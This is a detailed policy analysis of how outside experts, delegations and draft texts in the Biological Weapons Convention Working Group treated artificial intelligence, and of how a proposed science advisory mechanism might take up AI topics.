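The organisers judged both meetings a successful proof of concept. The meetings showed that scientists from 32 countries could discuss AI and accept a common account of the discussion within two days. There is little evidence that they achieved more. The exercise consisted of briefings and discussion, so its findings are informed opinion rather than measurements. The Trieste groups raised many of the same issues as the online forum. The organisers took this as a sign of how broad the subject is, but it may equally mean that the first stage had not narrowed the questions much.

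The participants deliberately made no recommendations, so they could record opposing views side by side and never had to agree on advice that a government might dislike. A real science body would have to agree on such advice and work with members nominated by governments, and the exercise tested neither difficulty.

The InterAcademy Partnership published the AI findings as the report of a "putative Science Advisor" and issued a separate report on procedure (InterAcademy Partnership, 2024, summary page). The AI report lists no funder. The organisation presented the results on 11 December 2024, more than nine months after Trieste, at a side event during the Working Group's fifth session. Twenty-six people attended in person and more than 50 watched online, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *BWC* (2024). The audience included people from China, India and Pakistan, and representatives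 of Iran and Pakistan asked about the roles and challenges of an advisory board. McGrath acknowledged that the idea needed more work, some of which could continue after such a board had started.

Twenty-six people attended the side event, a small turnout for a treaty with well over 180 members, but Iran's questions were valuable because Iran had helped cut down the science proposal in 2022. The event could do little to influence the larger negotiation. The following evening, Russia blocked a plan to hold a Special Conference that would have adopted the science and cooperation mechanisms.

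### Side events, science councils and track-two talks

NTI arranged a side event for 13 August 2025, the first of two days that the Working Group had set aside for science. The event presented a statement by the AIxBio Global Forum on biosecurity risks. The forum is an NTI-led platform where experts, policymakers and companies discuss AI and the life sciences. NTI (2025) describes the statement as a call on governments, industry, scientists and funders to act against misuse. The panel was also to discuss what the treaty's members in particular could do.

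Side events on AI became more common over the following months. The United Nations' *AI and the BWC* (2025) lists a 45-minute event of that name at 9 am on 11 December 2025. Governments hold side events too. On 15 December, the day the annual meeting was reduced to procedural matters, the United States held one on using AI to verify compliance with the treaty. The first question on the flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), was "What exactly is AI?", so the organisers evidently did not expect specialists.

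The International Science Council, which brings together 250 scientific unions, academies and other bodies, aimed at a much smaller audience. With a grant from the Geneva Science-Policy Interface, it set up an expert group in August 2024 to advise the Working Group. The group held two online discussions with the Friends of the Chair on science to find out what they needed, then wrote its 2025 paper in response. Forman, the science adviser at Trieste, was the lead author.

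Forman and colleagues mention AI only briefly in the paper. They list it with quantum computing as one of the technologies that make scientific change harder to assess, and include it among the kinds of expertise an advisory body would need. They mainly argue that such a body must be independent and able to take on any scientific question members put to it. They also remind scientists that the BWC is a political agreement to eliminate a class of weapons and does not govern science. Advisory bodies tend to have little direct access to national decision-makers, so their influence depends on delegations passing the advice on to their governments.

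This approach has an advantage for people worried about AI, because a body built for all of science would not need a new mandate each time the technology changed. But no one can use the body to examine AI until members create it.

#### Americans and Chinese in the same working group

Through track-two diplomacy, experts from rival countries can sometimes discuss what their governments cannot. INHR, an organisation with a base in Geneva and a US-registered parent, runs a track-two dialogue with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank. The dialogue is mainly about the safety of military AI. Its participants come from 13 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and include retired generals, diplomats and people from private companies.

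In May 2024, the dialogue convened a working group on AI and biology. Its members, who took part as individuals, met experts at the BWC in Geneva during 2025 and at AI conferences in Geneva and Shanghai. INHR/CNAS's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* presents the results and covers both general AI models and those trained mainly on biological data.

Most of the document's 20 recommendations concern what governments should do at home. It calls for governments to require safety evaluations of high-priority risks. It also calls for screening of DNA orders, which should extend to makers of desktop DNA-synthesis machines. For companies that release their models for anyone to download and modify, it recommends only that governments consider when limits might be appropriate. It advises testers not to confirm a suspected danger in the laboratory if doing so could create a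 dangerous organism or molecule.

Only one recommendation deals directly with the BWC. Under it, governments would consider a process or mechanism to give members expert support on biological weapons risks from AI and other new technologies. Fifteen organisations endorsed the document, among them Tianjin University's biosafety centre, a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Council on Strategic Risks in Washington. Their endorsements are good evidence that American and Chinese specialists can agree on fairly detailed measures, but weaker evidence about their governments. The recommendations do not necessarily reflect the views of every participant, and CNAS, whose experts helped draft them, has a policy of not endorsing such documents. Founders Pledge paid for the wider dialogue through a grant to INHR.

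### Briefings with the secretariat

UNIDIR has an advantage over most outside groups because it runs its briefings jointly with the Implementation Support Unit, the treaty's secretariat. A delegate who would ignore an invitation from a campaign group may well accept one from the secretariat. Clarissa Rios Rojas, the unit's political affairs officer, moderated both online sessions on AI. However, neither UNIDIR nor the unit can put the results of these briefings on the Working Group's agenda.

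The first briefing on AI, held on 26 November 2025, less than two weeks before the Working Group's seventh session, dealt with biological design tools. UNIDIR's *Cyberbiosecurity* (2025) announces a second briefing for 4 December, on the overlap between cybersecurity and biology. The February 2026 briefing on the most advanced AI systems had speakers from the European Union's AI Office, the Future of Life Institute, the Chinese organisation Concordia AI and the University of Cambridge. UNIDIR wanted it to focus on practical steps and contribute to the work of the Friends of the Chair on science.

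Four people spoke at the November session, according to UNIDIR's *How can the Biological Weapons Convention address the dual-use challenges* (2025): Cassidy Nelson, who directs biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience; Geoffrey Otim, who founded and runs SynBio Africa; Sana Zakaria, a senior research leader at RAND Europe; and Yensi Flores Bueso of University College Cork. UNIDIR's *Panelists' Recommendations* sets out what Nelson, Otim and Zakaria asked of states.

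#### Nelson's request for AI to come first

Nelson tied her requests to numbered paragraphs of the report that the Working Group was negotiating. She wanted members to adopt the annex that would create the science advisory mechanism, and to specify that its first "Broad Theme" would be AI and the life sciences. She argued that members should not spend another year choosing a subject after creating the mechanism, because AI developers update their models within weeks while diplomatic cycles take years.

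The proposal would save time once the mechanism existed, but AI could not become a broad theme before 2027, because the draft that delegates discussed in February 2026 leaves the choice of themes to the Review Conference. Some delegations also prefer wording that names no technology. Nelson's request should trouble them less than a permanent rule about AI would, since a later conference could replace the theme.

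She made three further suggestions:

- **A digital verification exercise.** The draft encouraged members to try out ways of checking compliance, which in the past had meant practice inspections of real sites. Nelson proposed a trial in which AI would search public information and trade data for signs of a simulated violation.
- **Computing power as assistance.** Article X covers the exchange of equipment, which people usually take to mean laboratory hardware. Nelson wanted it to include cloud computing and credits for secure access to AI models.
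- **Codes of conduct for AI developers.** Existing codes mostly address laboratory scientists. Nelson wanted the draft to mention people who work in AI and computational biology too.

The exercise would be cheaper than a physical inspection, and a simulated case would avoid accusing a real country. It would still have met some resistance, because several delegates had voiced concern in August 2025 about any use of "open sources" for verification.

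Her proposal on computing power would give poorer countries some of the resources they lack, which addresses the weakness in the hopeful view at Trieste. Suppliers would not have to ship hardware or publish the weights of sensitive models, the learned values that let anyone run them. But suppliers could also cut off access at any time, and countries that already complain about sanctions and export controls may not see that as the exchange Article X promised.

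Nelson wanted AI companies to adopt something similar to the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a set of principles for scientists' codes of conduct. The suggestion met a difficulty unrelated to AI. The United States had supported endorsing the guidelines in 2022, but twelve days after the briefing it told the Working Group that it could not accept a paragraph that endorsed them without mentioning other guidelines.

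#### What Otim and Zakaria wanted

Otim proposed a safety framework for AI in biological design, aligned with the BWC. It would make the filters that block dangerous requests more consistent, along with the rules that set users' access according to risk. It would also define "red zones", developers' responsibilities and the scope of audits. He wanted the framework to include training and support so that countries in the Global South could use beneficial tools with safeguards in place.

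This was the most ambitious of the three contributions and the hardest to implement through the treaty. The BWC binds states, but private companies and universities build many of the tools. The treaty has no body that could write technical standards or check whether developers followed them. Members could agree on the principles and let each government apply them, but the filters and access rules might then vary by country, which Otim hoped to prevent.

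Zakaria asked for much less. She wanted the future mechanism to share its findings on AI-enabled design tools promptly and openly, so that governments could use them when planning cooperation under Article X. Countries could also use them to look for gaps in their own laws and controls. Her text encourages states to act, describes cooperation as voluntary and offers help "upon their request". A delegation could have copied it into the draft almost unchanged, although it would have no effect until the mechanism had findings to report.

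These efforts were less independent than the number of organisations suggests. Forman worked on both the Trieste exercise and the International Science Council's paper, and Zakaria contributed to that paper before speaking for UNIDIR. Concordia AI endorsed the INHR recommendations and supplied a speaker for the February briefing. Several of these documents favour a science mechanism, partly because the same people repeated their advice in different settings. Delegates may still find the repetition useful, since few of them follow the subject closely.

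### Talking to people who move on

On 20 and 21 August 2026, during the Working Group's ninth session, UNIDIR and the secretariat held two discussions alongside the official meeting. One was about the design of the science mechanism. At the other, researchers demonstrated tools that governments could use without waiting for a verification system. UNIDIR (2026) describes an index from RAND that grades AI-enabled biological tools by risk, to flag the most dangerous ones early while leaving responsible research alone. A Hamburg project, still at an early stage, was training an AI model to detect when someone had replaced a bacterial strain in an industrial process with one that produces something harmful.

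Delegates had a lot of other work on those two days. The Chair had moved most of the negotiation into small closed groups, including one on science that Pakistan led. Some smaller delegations complained privately that they could not keep up with all the groups. Experts without a seat on a delegation could not follow the drafting as they had in 2025, and a diplomat working alone had to choose between attending a talk about AI tools and negotiating the text.

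The effect of persuading a diplomat may also not last, because governments rotate their staff. Before the 2022 conference, outside organisations worked hard to teach diplomats how scientific advice works. CBW Events estimated that by February 2026 perhaps only a handful of the national delegates had had that training, and that its absence showed in some of what they said. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Presentation of IAP 'Proof-of-Concept' exercise for a Scientific Advisory Body* (2024), the announcement for the Trieste side event, had listed the Chair's assistant, Leandro Antunes Mariosi, among the speakers. He left for another diplomatic post at the end of the February session, with ten days of official negotiation left.

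## What delegations said about AI, and what reached the draft text

Outside experts could brief delegates on AI, but only governments could write it into the Working Group's report. In October 2025, the draft had seven paragraphs of recommendations on science, none of which mentioned AI. Two referred to "emerging and converging technologies", a phrase that could include AI but was too broad to assign anyone work on it. Delegates had deliberately asked for broad wording, and some of their reasoning was sound.

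### The working papers

The Working Group first discussed science in August 2023. Governments submitted many papers for that session, and CBW Events singled out the six that delegates referred to most often. It lists only one relevant paper for each of the two sessions that discussed science in 2024. Two more papers followed in August 2025.

| Session | Submitted by | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | United States (WP.4) | Scientific developments |
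| August 2023 | United Kingdom (WP.8) | Examples of scientific advances relevant to a new review process |
| August 2023 | Iran (WP.12) | Scientific developments, and cooperation under Article X |
| August 2023 | United Kingdom (WP.9) | Important elements of a science review process |
| August 2023 | Russia (WP.16) | The science advisory mechanism |
| August 2023 | Iran (WP.19) | The science advisory mechanism |
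| August 2024 | United Kingdom (WP.6) | Scientific developments or the mechanism |
| December 2024 | European Union (WP.17) | Scientific developments or the mechanism |
| August 2025 | Russia (WP.2) | Fundamental principles of the science advisory mechanism |
| August 2025 | Chile (WP.5) | A plan for science measures, with a focus on biosafety, biocustody and biosecurity |

The British paper WP.8 looks most like a survey of the science itself, but its full title, as UNODA lists it, presents the advances as examples "relevant to a new structured science and technology review process". The paper is eight pages long, and its four-page companion, WP.9, is about setting up that process, according to a CBW Events catalogue of British documents. Russia's three-page 2025 paper also concerned the design of the mechanism, while Chile's six-page paper proposed a plan of measures. CBW Events' *Biological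 Weapons Convention Working Group* lists the titles and lengths of both.

None of these four titles refers to AI, though the papers may discuss it. The titles suggest that the three governments were more concerned with how the treaty should deal with science in general than with any one technology.

Papers on science became rarer while AI models were improving quickly. When the August 2026 session opened, its only working paper came from Iran and concerned attacks on peaceful medical and biological facilities. Once the Chair began circulating drafts in 2025, delegations could propose changes to the wording directly, without explaining their reasoning. Governments therefore had less reason to set out their views on AI in writing, so the decline in papers does not necessarily mean they had lost interest in science.

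### New threats and access to technology

Delegations' views on science mostly followed their views on the treaty as a whole. According to CBW Events, in August 2025 the delegations that cared most about security wanted reviews of science to help them understand new threats, while those that cared most about development stressed the benefits for international cooperation. Neither group criticised the other's priorities.

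The United States set out the security view in a working paper written after the 2022 conference. It wanted members to examine how technology had changed and "what the bioweapons threats of today and tomorrow look like". On 19 August 2025, India introduced a paper on national implementation that it had written with the United States. The Indian delegate said that advances in science bring great benefits but "also lower the barriers for misuse", and that terrorist groups may have more access to biological knowledge and tools than ever (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, *Revised Statement by India on Working Paper on National Implementation*, 2025).

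This is close to the argument that AI helps novices, although India applied it to science and technology in general. But India belongs only partly to the security side. A year later it asked for any verification arrangements to apply to all members in an "equal and non-discriminatory manner", a common concern of countries that expect others to write the rules.

Countries that stress development base their position on Article X, which promises the fullest possible exchange. Many of them import much of their biotechnology, so they could see a list of worrying technologies as an early draft of a list of things that exporters will refuse to sell. The Working Group's mandate gives them some support, because under it the group's measures should help scientific research and economic development and avoid "any negative impacts".

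Both views appear in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), dated 1 October. Its second annex contains a draft decision to create the cooperation mechanism, and the preamble repeats conclusions from earlier Review Conferences. Members recall that states should not use Article III "to impose restrictions and/or limitations on transfers" for peaceful purposes, and in the next passage they cite a call for "effective national export controls".

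If a government stopped a company from giving foreign laboratories access to a powerful biological model, it could cite the passage on export controls, and the laboratories' governments could cite the one on restrictions. Both passages depend on the purpose of the transfer, which is hard to establish for a general tool because its users may later decide to use it for something else. The development argument is strongest for models that help with vaccines or crop disease and carry little risk, and it offers less guidance on models that could do serious harm.

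Even so, the August 2025 debate gave some reason to think that the two sides could agree on rules for AI. Some delegations acknowledged that promoting responsible innovation would support the right to peaceful uses. They added that the arrangements would have to suit very different research conditions around the world. On that view, safety rules protect access, provided poorer countries help to write them and can afford to follow them.

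#### China's statement with Brazil and Pakistan

On 13 August 2025, China made a statement, also on behalf of Brazil and Pakistan, about the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines rather than AI (UNODA, 2025). China wanted the Working Group to recognise the guidelines.

In October 2025, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs drew attention to the possible misuse of biotechnology and supported voluntary use of the guidelines. It also called a verification mechanism "the most effective means for ensuring compliance". China therefore prefers voluntary principles for scientists and formal checks on states. Under that arrangement, most AI developers would be subject only to the voluntary principles.

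#### A short debate

The Chair had set aside two days in August 2025 for science, but by lunchtime on the second day nobody else wanted to speak. Attendance had also fallen, because many delegates had gone to help colleagues at the negotiations on a plastics treaty. The daily report on the debate does not mention AI, even though NTI had planned its side event on AI and biosecurity for the first day.

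The report summarizes many speeches briefly, so some delegations may have raised AI without being recorded as doing so. If they did, the subject apparently did not cause disagreement. Delegates argued instead about duplicating existing work. Some pointed out that the World Health Organization already had guidance on responsible research and that the International Organization for Standardization had relevant standards. They did not want a BWC process to overlook this work.

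### From the rolling text to the August 2026 draft

On 28 July 2025, the Chair sent members a "rolling text", a working draft that he expected to change as they commented. He called it a tool for discussion rather than an outcome. Its nine pages included a science section on codes of conduct, guidelines, regulations and ways to anticipate new developments. He left out the science and cooperation mechanisms, which he was handling separately.

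Some paragraphs of the rolling text named particular technologies, but CBW Events does not identify them, so it is unclear whether AI was among them. Several delegates warned against being so specific, and some asked for "technology-agnostic" language. Most speakers supported the suggestions in the text, at least in principle, so the objection was mainly to the wording.

The October draft followed this advice. Its Annex I contains the recommendations on all seven of the Working Group's topics. The phrase "artificial intelligence" does not occur in it, while "emerging and converging technologies" occurs twice. Gene editing and DNA synthesis are also missing. Apart from one paragraph on the Tianjin guidelines, the science recommendations were as follows:

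| Paragraph | Who would act | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | States | Promote responsible science through voluntary codes of conduct, ethics teaching and awareness-raising |
| 10 | States | Stay alert to "emerging and converging technologies" and share their national approaches |
| 11 | States | Share their views on the opportunities and risks of scientific advances, if they wish |
| 12 | States | Use foresight techniques to give early warning of technologies open to misuse, if they wish |
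| 13 | States | Take national circumstances and international instruments into account when they develop measures against misuse |
| 14 | The Implementation Support Unit | Help to collect the views of a regionally balanced set of experts, within existing resources |

AI fits under these headings. "Converging" usually refers to fields that combine to do something neither could do alone, and AI-assisted biology is an example. A government that wanted to submit a paper on language models, or to teach software engineers about the treaty, could cite several paragraphs in support.

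A government that did nothing about AI could also claim to be following them. Paragraph 13 comes closest to demanding regulation, because it concerns measures to "prohibit and prevent" deliberate misuse arising from new technologies. Read closely, however, it only sets out what states should bear in mind while they develop the necessary measures, and each government would decide for itself whether AI made any necessary.

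Only paragraph 14 gives a task to a particular body, the secretariat, which would help members hear from experts, perhaps through panel sessions on risks and opportunities. The secretariat would not have to choose AI as a subject, write an assessment, or report on what governments had done. The October draft would also raise its staff from four to seven, but does not make any of the three new posts responsible for AI.

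Other parts of Annex I leave similar openings. Under one paragraph, governments should review their national laws on "dual-use materials, technologies, science", meaning those with both peaceful and harmful uses. These could include biological AI models. The same paragraph encourages codes of conduct and standards for managing biological risk at "relevant facilities", and a later one mentions private laboratories and research institutions. An AI company with no laboratory would probably not think either description applied to it.

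#### Fourteen more versions

CBW Events' catalogue lists fourteen versions of the draft between 1 December 2025 and 27 August 2026. The last, known as Rev.7, is 33 pages long. From December 2025 the Chair marked text green if delegates had agreed it in a formal meeting and yellow if they had agreed it only in informal talks. Around half the draft was green when the December session closed, according to Guthrie (2025). By 18 August 2026, 90.6% of it was green.

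CBW Events' daily reports on the August 2026 session mention AI only in connection with the Chair's opening remarks. They record no proposal to add AI to the draft and no argument about adding it. The changes they describe to the science text concern the advisory mechanism, such as how often it would report and who would sit on its smaller committee. The reports do not reproduce all 33 pages of Rev.7, which may mention AI somewhere. They do show that no delegation made wording on AI one of its main demands at the next-to-last session.

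### Should the text name AI?

Some delegates wanted technology-neutral wording because they expected the text to become part of a decision by a Review Conference or a Special Conference. Such decisions have to last for years, while science advances and new areas of concern emerge. These delegates could point to the treaty itself, whose definitions do not list controlled technologies. Many analysts believe this is why the treaty has been able to cover the life sciences for five decades.

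Recent experience partly supports them. Less than two years after the Trieste meeting, AI design had moved beyond proteins to whole viruses. A recommendation limited to protein design tools would have become too narrow before the Working Group finished its report.

The gene-editing technique CRISPR is a similar case. It was often cited as an example of a new technology with worrying uses, and CBW Events notes that perceptions of it have changed even in the short time since it left the experimental stage. If members had drawn up a list some years ago, CRISPR might well have been at the top and language models might not have appeared.

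Naming some technologies in a text also raises a legal concern, because a government may later argue that the omission of others was deliberate. This would be a serious problem in Article I, where the general purpose criterion now makes the ban complete without a list.

But the Working Group was not rewriting Article I. A ban can work without naming the technologies it covers, because it only requires people to refrain from something. Annex I is supposed to list actions to take, which must be specific enough for people to carry out. Recommending that governments examine AI would not make a weapon designed without AI any less illegal.

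The delegates' concern that wording would become dated applies mainly to narrow terms. "Protein design tools" was soon out of date, but "artificial intelligence" would still have covered the newer models. Members could also include a reference to AI in the work planned for a single five-year period, then replace it at the next Review Conference without changing the permanent text.

The drafters had already used wording that gives examples without excluding others. In the paragraph on confidence-building measures, a future review would consider changes "including but not limited to" the proposals members have already made. The paragraph on help for victims of an attack refers to organisations "such as" the World Health Organization and names three others. The phrase "emerging and converging technologies, including artificial intelligence" would likewise have named AI in the text on science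 without excluding other technologies.

Those three extra words would probably have made little difference by themselves, since states would still only have had to stay alert and share their views. But a delegation that wanted to discuss AI would have had an agreed text to cite, and an official at home would have had a reason to bring the ministry responsible for computing into meetings about the BWC. Such a prompt could matter in a small foreign ministry, where one person may handle several treaties.

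Members could also have assigned work that covered AI without naming it. They could have required the secretariat to report each year on the technologies that had changed most since its last report, or asked every government to describe how it deals with them. AI would almost certainly have featured in the first such report. The October recommendations contain no requirement of this kind. They are weak as much because they use verbs such as "encouraged" and "invited" as because they don't name AI, so adding the name alone would leave most of the problem in place.

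### How the Tianjin guidelines lost ground

Naming something in a draft can lead to a dispute, as it did with the Tianjin guidelines. The guidelines are ten principles that institutions and governments can use to write or improve codes of conduct for scientists, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *International Guidelines for Biosecurity Ethics*. They are voluntary and concern risks from rapid advances in biology.

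The guidelines should have been easy to agree on. Tianjin University in China and the Johns Hopkins center in the United States developed them after discussions among scientists from 21 countries. The InterAcademy Partnership also took part and endorsed the result. China sent the guidelines to the UN Secretary-General in the *Letter dated 23 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China* (United Nations, 2021).

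Under paragraph 9 of the October 2025 draft, members would "welcome" the guidelines as "one of the useful models" for voluntary use, a phrase that already implied there were others. In diplomatic drafting, "welcome" signals less approval than "endorse", which would recommend the guidelines, but more than "take note", which would do little more than record that they exist.

A friendlier group of participants went further at a workshop for Southeast Asia in November 2025. The co-chairs' summary supported "endorsing" the guidelines as "a practical model", and participants welcomed a Chinese proposal for practical cooperation on biosafety and biosecurity (UNODA, 2025). The summary placed the guidelines alongside the right to peaceful uses of biotechnology and the views of developing countries, so the guidelines had become part of a broader Chinese message about cooperation.

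The United States had supported endorsing the guidelines in 2022, but in December 2025 it objected to singling them out (Guthrie, 2025, *The opening day of the Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group*). Members could still have compromised by adding another set of guidelines to the sentence.

By August 2026 the draft sentence on the guidelines used the verb "acknowledge", and the argument had become harder to settle. On the first day of the session, the United States proposed deleting the sentence, while Iran wanted the weaker "take note". Russia indicated that it disagreed with the US position. China noted that earlier text had used "endorse" and said that "acknowledge" was as far as it could go. CBW Events reported no settlement by the end of that week.

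Nobody in this account argued that the ten principles were wrong. The December objection was that other guidelines were missing, and the August report gives no reason for the deletion the United States proposed. Whatever the motive, a document with a Chinese city in its name and a Chinese campaign behind it had become a question of who would get credit, even though an American institution had helped write it.

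A proposal to name an AI safety standard could run into the same trouble. Many of the best-known AI companies are American or Chinese, and so are many of the experts who write guidelines for them. If the draft recommended one country's framework, delegates from the other would have reason to ask for a second framework, a weaker verb or no reference at all. A standard with authors from both countries might do better, but the Tianjin guidelines also had authors from both.

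The comparison works less well for a plain reference to artificial intelligence, because mentioning a subject gives no institution a diplomatic success. Some governments might still fear that the reference would lead to restrictions, and others might prefer neutral wording. But they would be arguing about the treaty's future work, not also about whether to approve a rival's document.

### Speeches about AI

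The Chair was much more direct than the draft when he opened the August 2026 session. He mentioned the viruses that scientists had designed with AI and warned that a gap might emerge between these abilities and members' collective capacity to understand how to govern them and prevent misuse. He said that closing that gap "is precisely why our work here matters."

He described the development as a "convergence of AI and biology", which is close to the draft's "converging technologies", so his remarks help show what that broad phrase can mean in practice. But they create no obligation, and a government that later preferred a narrower reading could ignore them.

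António Guterres's warning about AI and biological weapons has a similar status. As UN Secretary-General, he can draw public attention to a danger, but he has no vote in the Working Group and cannot propose text. The Chair can propose text, but he needs every member to accept it. Two of the clearest warnings about AI came from people whose job was to urge the members on, and who could name a danger more easily in a speech because nobody else had to approve the wording.

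Speeches and drafts normally differ somewhat, because an opening address should explain why a negotiation matters, while the final report can contain only what members will accept. The difference would matter less if delegations had responded to the Chair's warning with proposals. He asked those with difficulties to suggest "clear and concrete alternative wording". The disputes that CBW Events recorded that day were about verification, funding, the Tianjin guidelines and confidence-building measures.

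By then it was late to introduce a new subject. Guthrie observed that the group had moved from discussing concepts, including the role of scientific advice, to legalistic work on the text. He suggested reminding delegates of those concepts before the last session. Delegates who joined in 2026 could have heard little about the science itself, even if they had spent a good deal of time on the wording of the science paragraphs.

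Members agree to each green paragraph provisionally, and if they don't later agree on the whole report, no government has to stand by what it accepted earlier. A delegation could therefore still ask to add AI to a green paragraph, but this would give others a reason to reopen paragraphs they disliked, with only five days of official negotiation left after August. When the August session ended, 93.5% of the draft was green or yellow.

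The Chair also warned that if the report only starts a new process, members might have to wait until the Eleventh Review Conference, in 2032, to put the results into effect. Such a delay would affect any recommendation about a fast-moving technology. He wanted the group to find ways for the 2027 conference to implement some decisions immediately. Governments can already do what the October 2025 paragraphs on vigilance and foresight recommend.

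## How the proposed science advisory mechanism would handle AI

Most of the science recommendations in Annex I leave each government to decide whether to look at AI. Annex III of the same draft report would give some of that work to scientists, through a new Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism. A Review Conference or a Special Conference could create the mechanism by adopting the decision in the annex. The mechanism could study new developments and advise members, but it would have no authority over policy.

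The BWC Working Group's draft of 1 October 2025 sets out the plan in detail, and delegates changed parts of it in February and August 2026. As of 27 August 2026, some provisions were still in square brackets, meaning delegations had not agreed on the wording, and others were green, meaning provisionally agreed.

### Three bodies

The mechanism would have two standing bodies, the Review Group and the Reporting Committee, and it could add temporary working groups on single subjects.

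| | Review Group | Reporting Committee | Temporary working group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | One expert from each state party that nominates one | Up to 25 experts | Up to 15 experts, including people from outside the mechanism |
| Who appoints them | Each government | The Review Conference, from governments' nominees | The group's chair proposes names, and states approve them by not objecting |
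| Who pays | All members, for the meeting | All members, for the meetings and the experts' costs | All members, voluntary donors, or both |
| Meetings | Four days a year | Two meetings a year of three days each, plus informal ones online | As the group's chair decides |
| Reports to | States parties, every year | States parties, through the Review Group | The Reporting Committee and the Review Group, then the annual meeting |

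The Review Group, which is meant to include every country, would hold a general discussion of a subject and write a broad review. The Reporting Committee would then study the same subject and draw up findings and recommendations. Its members would serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. Temporary working groups would take on narrow issues that need more specialised knowledge. The Trieste exercise rehearsed a similar arrangement without the temporary groups.

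These rules could leave the standing bodies short of people who understand AI. Each government would choose one expert for the Review Group, and because the treaty is about disease, many would probably choose a microbiologist or a public health official. The Reporting Committee would draw its members from the same pool. The October draft also says that committee members should come from research institutions, universities, "biological industry companies", and defence and military organisations. It does not list AI companies. An AI specialist at a university could serve, but only if a government used its one nomination on that person. Temporary working groups would be more flexible, because their chairs could also invite industry experts to contribute to meetings.

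Travel costs could narrow the pool of experts further. In February 2026 delegates agreed that members' compulsory contributions would pay for the experts on the Reporting Committee. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026), Canada accepted this on condition that the experts really were independent, since members don't normally pay for one another's representatives to attend meetings. The October draft includes no similar funding for experts in the Review Group, so a poorer country might have to pay for its expert's travel or find a donor.

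#### Annual or five-yearly reports

Under the October draft, the mechanism would present its work to the Meeting of States Parties every year. Some delegations wanted only the Review Conference to consider its reports. Russia cited Article XII, which links the review of new science to that conference. The United Kingdom replied that a mechanism which "saves up five annual reports for a review conference" would seriously undermine its own advice. Singapore and Panama also wanted yearly reports, according to the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, an automatic transcript of the debate on 18 August 2026.

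The British argument is especially strong for AI, because a 2028 report on language models would be four years old by the 2032 conference. The next day a small group led by Pakistan found a compromise in which the Review Group would report to states parties every year and the Review Conference would receive a compilation covering five years. CBW Events reported that delegates then turned the three relevant paragraphs green.

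The compromise may delay reports because of the order in which the two bodies meet. Under the October timetable, the Review Group meets within 90 days of the annual meeting, and the Reporting Committee meets later in the year. If the committee must report through the Review Group, a study it finishes in October might not move forward until the group meets again early the following year. Germany had warned about this sequence when Iran proposed that the Review Group consider the committee's report before a Review Conference. Members could avoid the delay by changing the order of the meetings or by letting the Review Group forward a report between sessions.

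#### Starting the mechanism

Under a plan that gained support in February 2026, the mechanism's chair would consult governments and compile a list of committee members for the Review Conference to adopt. But if only the Review Conference can create the mechanism, there will be no chair to compile the first list beforehand. CBW Events saw a strong case for a special arrangement for the first round.

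France asked what would happen if the conference could not agree on the 25 names, since the next chance might come five years later. The Chair put the question off. In August delegates agreed on how to fill vacancies. The conference would choose up to ten reserves, and states parties would meet informally, perhaps online, to select a replacement. That would prevent a resignation from stalling the committee, but it would not help if the conference had failed to appoint one.

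Under the version that delegates mostly agreed to on 18 August 2026, the Review Conference would also have to renew the mechanism's mandate. Only the words "by consensus" remained in dispute. Some delegations had wanted the mechanism to continue until a conference decided to end it, so a single objection could not have stopped it.

### How AI could become a subject

The Review Conference would choose "broad themes" for the mechanism. States parties or the mechanism could then propose specific topics, and under the October draft the annual meeting could assign topics within those themes. If the 2027 conference chose AI and the life sciences as a theme, as Cassidy Nelson proposed, the experts could start examining new AI results without asking for a wider mandate. A theme such as vaccine production would cover only some uses of AI.

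A later change might still let an AI topic outside the theme reach the experts. On 18 August 2026 the Chair read out a sentence under which the Review Group would discuss the topics that the Review Conference assigned "as well as any additional topic approved by state parties". Delegates agreed on a version of that paragraph on 21 August, according to the United Nations transcript. The sentence does not specify how states parties would approve a topic, and some delegations do not want the annual meeting to take such decisions.

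Delegates also disagreed about how much freedom the experts should have. In February, Russia wanted the mechanism to consider scientific issues "upon request of the States Parties", arguing that individual experts should not act on their own account. Cuba and Nicaragua supported the change. One opponent of the change warned that scientists who may look only where governments tell them "will not see everything". Germany feared that the change might make the mechanism need repeated requests to do its ordinary work, and Norway wanted it to be free to look at developments without being asked, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript.

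By August a similar phrase had appeared in the paragraph on the mechanism's functions. In the text that the Chair read out, the mechanism would monitor developments and report on them to states parties "upon their request". Read strictly, this would prevent the experts from warning governments about an AI model that no government had asked about. However, another rule in the October draft lets any member of a standing body add an item to that body's agenda if the item falls within its mandate. The International Science Council's *Science and technology BWC* (2025) proposes continuous assessment, including horizon scanning (searching for developments before they become urgent), which would be hard to do if experts had to wait for a request.

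The argument over the words "by consensus" is partly about who controls the choice of theme. Iran and Russia wanted to state that the Review Conference would decide on themes by consensus. Panama, Italy, Canada and others wanted to delete the phrase because the conference has its own rules of procedure, which they did not think the Working Group should amend. Paragraph 2, probably the one containing the phrase, was still open when the August session ended. Russia had objected to a compromise text and preferred to keep the Chair's earlier wording, including all the bracketed text.

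#### Guthrie's criticism

Richard Guthrie thinks many delegates misunderstand how science advice works. They picture policymakers asking a question, experts answering it, and policymakers acting on the answer. He calls this view linear and says the real process is messy. The wording of a question can strongly influence the advice. Experts may also know something important that the policymakers do not, and the process can fail if the experts have no way of telling them.

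AI is a good test of his criticism. Suppose members asked whether AI helps untrained people make biological weapons. The experts could cite the laboratory trial or the computer-based one. Both are relevant, but their results differ, and neither fully answers the question. A useful adviser would ask whether members meant planning or laboratory work, and whether they meant complete beginners or trained biologists. The adviser might also volunteer that members should worry more about a state programme than about beginners.

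A fixed sequence of reports leaves little room for experts and diplomats to work out a question together. Guthrie warned that too many reporting rules could produce a poor style of advice, on international cooperation as well as on security. He suggested that delegates ask colleagues at home which scientific advice had recently been useful to them. The October draft helps a little by letting the mechanism propose its own topics, but it includes no regular step for this kind of discussion.

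### Creating a working group between conferences

A temporary working group would be the natural way to study a sudden AI result. Under the October draft, the Reporting Committee could recommend one, and the mechanism's chair could then propose it to states parties. The group would be set up only if there was enough money and the proposal passed a written silence procedure, meaning that nobody objected before a deadline.

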